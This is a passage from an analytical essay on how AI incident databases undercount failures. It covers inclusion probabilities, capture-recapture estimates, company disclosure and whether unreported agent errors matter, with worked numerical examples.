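| Expected entries from internal events | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| All expected entries | 73 | 59 |

Entries fall by about a fifth because the internal share of events rises from 50% to 80%. The number of entries accurately reflects the decline in public events but barely reflects the more than threefold rise in internal events. Entries would not have fallen without a drop in public events. If public events had stayed at 500 while internal events rose to 1,500, expected entries would have gone from 73 to 74 even though total events doubled.

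This seems to contradict Mengesha and colleagues, who argue that comparisons over time are more reliable than totals because stable biases cancel out. If a database records 1% of events in both years, twice as many events produce twice as many entries. In the example, each kind of event keeps the same chance of being recorded, but the average chance across all events falls from 7.3% to 3.0% because a larger share of events are of the kind that is rarely recorded.

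The argument therefore works for a narrowly defined kind of event but can fail for a whole database. Mengesha and colleagues do recommend narrow questions, and their method requires an analyst to state who is at risk, what exposes them, which harm counts and over what period. An analyst who followed that advice could count internal events separately, but would have very few to count. With 0.4 expected entries in the first year and 1.2 in the second, there is a 22% chance that the database would hold no internal events from either year.

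The share of events that a database includes can also change over time within one kind of event. Mengesha and colleagues' study of chatbots and self-harm estimates that harmful conversations rose from 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025, while individual cases in the AIID rose from two to six. That is one case per 1.2 million harmful conversations in 2024 and one per 670,000 in 2025, almost double the rate. But with so few cases, the difference could easily be chance. Most of the recorded cases also involve actual suicide or self-harm, whereas the estimates cover any conversation in which the chatbot responded badly. These data therefore can't show whether the inclusion rate was stable.

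A company can quickly raise the count by disclosing more. If the share of internal events that companies disclose rose from 2% to 4%, database entries for those events would double with no increase in failures. OpenAI gave a small example when it released six reports at once under its new disclosure policy.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes two opposing effects of media attention on the incident count. When AI attracts more attention, people report more incidents, so entries rise together with use. As AI becomes routine, a single failure attracts less coverage, so a growing share goes unreported. Trout and colleagues suspect the second effect is much stronger. Their report concerns insurance for AI agents, and its lead author works at a company set up to underwrite them.

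By their figures, incidents in the AIID involving generative AI or the most advanced models roughly doubled between 2023 and 2025, while companies' spending on access to such models through programming interfaces grew 25-fold. Incidents per dollar fell to 8.7% of their 2023 level, a drop by a factor of about 11.5. The same drop would result if the systems became 11.5 times less likely to cause an incident, if incidents became 11.5 times less likely to enter the database, or if both likelihoods fell by a factor of 3.4. Spending is also an imperfect measure of exposure, and the figure leaves out use by the consumers involved in many of the incidents.

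Trout and colleagues combine several such series and conclude that advanced AI is probably becoming more reliable per unit of use. Their index of incidents uses the AIID, lawsuits, and figures that OpenAI and Anthropic publish on matters such as banned accounts. Relative to an index of use, it fell by more than 80% in two years. When they repeated the calculation without each possible pair of series, the ratio fell in 35 of 36 versions and rose only in the one that left out both the AIID and the lawsuits. They attribute that exception partly to missing company data for 2023, which is plausible. But the finding still relies on at least one of those two series, which count only public cases, and both would fall relative to use if a growing share of incidents went unreported. Trout and colleagues describe the true number of failures inside companies as unknown.

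### Comparing lists to estimate what is missing

Statisticians have a method for estimating how many cases are missing from every list. It is called capture-recapture, because ecologists developed it to count animals. They catch and mark some animals, release them, and later see how many of a second catch carry a mark. With two lists of events, the estimate is:

*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ ÷ *m*

Here *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of events on each list, and *m* is the number on both. Suppose one database has 60 events, another has 40, and 12 appear in both. The second database contains 12 of the first one's 60 events, or 20%. If it also contains 20% of all events, then its 40 events imply a total of 200. The two databases together contain 88 different events, so 112 would be missing from both.

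The estimate is sound only if being on one list doesn't affect an event's chance of being on the other, and if every event has some chance of being found. Incident databases meet neither condition, because the AIID, AIM and the AIAAIC Repository index similar public reports, as Paeth and colleagues note, and take most of them from the press.

Suppose 1,000 events occur and the press covers 100 of them. One database includes 60 of the 100 and the other includes 40, selected independently. They would have about 24 events in common, and the formula would give 60 × 40 ÷ 24 = 100. That is a good estimate of the number of events in the news, but it leaves out the 900 that the press never covered. Adding a third or fourth database built on the same newspapers would only make the estimate of 100 more precise.

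Press coverage also inflates the overlap between the databases, because the most famous cases tend to appear in both. If both were more likely to include stories that many newspapers had carried, they might share 30 events instead of 24. The estimate would then fall to 80, which is lower than the true number of events the press covered, even before counting those it missed.

Nobody appears to have published the overlap between databases that this calculation needs. Allmendinger and colleagues combined the three main databases and reported 2,872 incidents from the AIID and AIAAIC together and 6,129 from AIM. They merged each AIM record that duplicated an AIID or AIAAIC incident into that incident, but did not report how many they merged. The 2,872 therefore include an unstated number of incidents that were also in AIM.

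Even with that number, matching errors would distort the estimate. Allmendinger and colleagues instructed their language model to keep records separate when in doubt, because a missed match only leaves a duplicate, while a false match removes an incident. This is sensible when compiling a list, but in capture-recapture every missed match raises the estimate. If the model missed six of the 24 shared events in the example, the estimate would rise from 100 to 133.

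Kumar and colleagues counted the duplicates among their sources. But those sources include existing incident databases, so some of the overlap between their registry and the AIID exists because they searched those databases.

The method can work better where several groups observe events directly. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (Zens and Sigman, 2026) uses a more elaborate version to estimate deaths at sea between 2014 and 2025. Zens and Sigman took 1,562 fatal incidents from a database run by the UN's migration agency and sorted the sources for each into four lists: international organisations, government bodies such as coast guards, charities and other non-governmental groups, and the media. Their model allows for one list influencing another, for instance when journalists repeat a government press release. They estimate that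 between 2,170 and 2,952 fatal incidents occurred, so the database had recorded between 53% and 72% of them.

Zens and Sigman also describe a problem that would arise in trying this with the AIID. One team collected all the reports, and if it found an incident through a UN agency, it might not have noted that a newspaper covered it too. The newspaper would then appear to have missed the incident. The AIID has similar gaps, because at least one contributor stops looking for articles once new ones add nothing of interest. The insurer's restored table has a further problem, because its witnesses all work for the same company, while rescue ships, coast guards and survivors can each learn of a shipwreck separately.

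A useful second list would have to come from a source other than the news. Trout and colleagues want insurers to build a shared database that combines public incidents with private information from policyholders. A company might tell its insurer about an agent failure that it would never announce, and researchers could check how many of these failures were also in the AIID. But policyholders often pay the first part of any loss themselves, so they have no reason to file a claim for a deleted database table that a colleague restored in an hour. Even the two lists together would miss most of these small, quickly fixed failures.

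### Whether the missing events matter

Even if all these calculations are right, one could argue that little of importance is hidden, because a serious failure is much harder to keep inside a company than a restored table or a misfiled document. Such a failure affects customers or other firms, who can make it public. More employees know about it, so a leak is more likely, as happened with the outage at Amazon. It may also be serious enough that the law requires a report. On this view, inclusion probability rises with severity, and the databases miss many events but only a small part of the harm.

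Suppose, again using invented values, that a severe event has a 95% chance of detection, 80% of attribution, 95% of recording, 60% of disclosure, 90% of capture and 95% of falling within scope. Its inclusion probability is then 0.37, about 500 times that of the internal event in the first table. If there were 10,000 minor internal failures that cost $500 each in staff time and ten severe ones that cost $5 million each, the database would record about 11 of the 10,010 events, or 0.1%, but those 11 would account for about a third of the total cost.

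This pattern has some support outside AI. Zens and Sigman estimate that the migration database includes 62% to 81% of deaths and 53% to 72% of fatal incidents. The share of deaths is higher because sinkings with many victims are more likely to be reported than those with one or two.

This is a good reason not to treat 1,400 missing events as 1,400 missing disasters. But the argument defines severity as the harm that finally resulted, which can depend on luck, such as whether the insurer's backup worked. Tang and colleagues found damage that was hard to reverse in only 11 of 1,372 damaging episodes, or about one in 125. If that ratio held inside companies and a database recorded 37% of the hard-to-reverse cases, each entry would stand for about 340 damaging episodes, nearly all of which somebody had put right. The ratio is uncertain because it comes from developers who published their coding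 sessions and from severity labels that experts often disputed. But any estimate of how often agents damage systems needs to include the damage that was repaired.

Severe harm may also be hard to notice when it is spread across many people. Suppose an agent at the insurer calculates 500,000 payments a year and underpays 2% of them by $30. Customers lose $300,000 in total, but none of them loses enough to hire a lawyer, and most never check the amount they receive. Journalists have no single event to report, as they would with a sudden loss of the same size. Mengesha and colleagues' example of the biased credit-scoring model has the same features. Inclusion probability here depends on how much each person loses, so the total could grow for years without raising it.

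Even severe events may go unreported. In the hospital studies, severity made little difference to whether an event was reported. Companies might report severe events more often, because losing a database is more surprising than a death in hospital. Severe events also trigger legal reporting duties, but these would add little to an incident database because most of the resulting reports are confidential.

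Testing the argument would require a sample of severe failures from private records, because the known severe incidents all became public.

Near misses are the clearest exception to the argument because by definition they cause no harm, so nothing draws attention to them. They can still matter a great deal for prevention, as the United Airlines crew's narrow escape near Dulles shows. If a database contained only deletions of data that had no backup, engineers would have a few memorable examples but could not learn how often a backup alone had prevented a similar loss.
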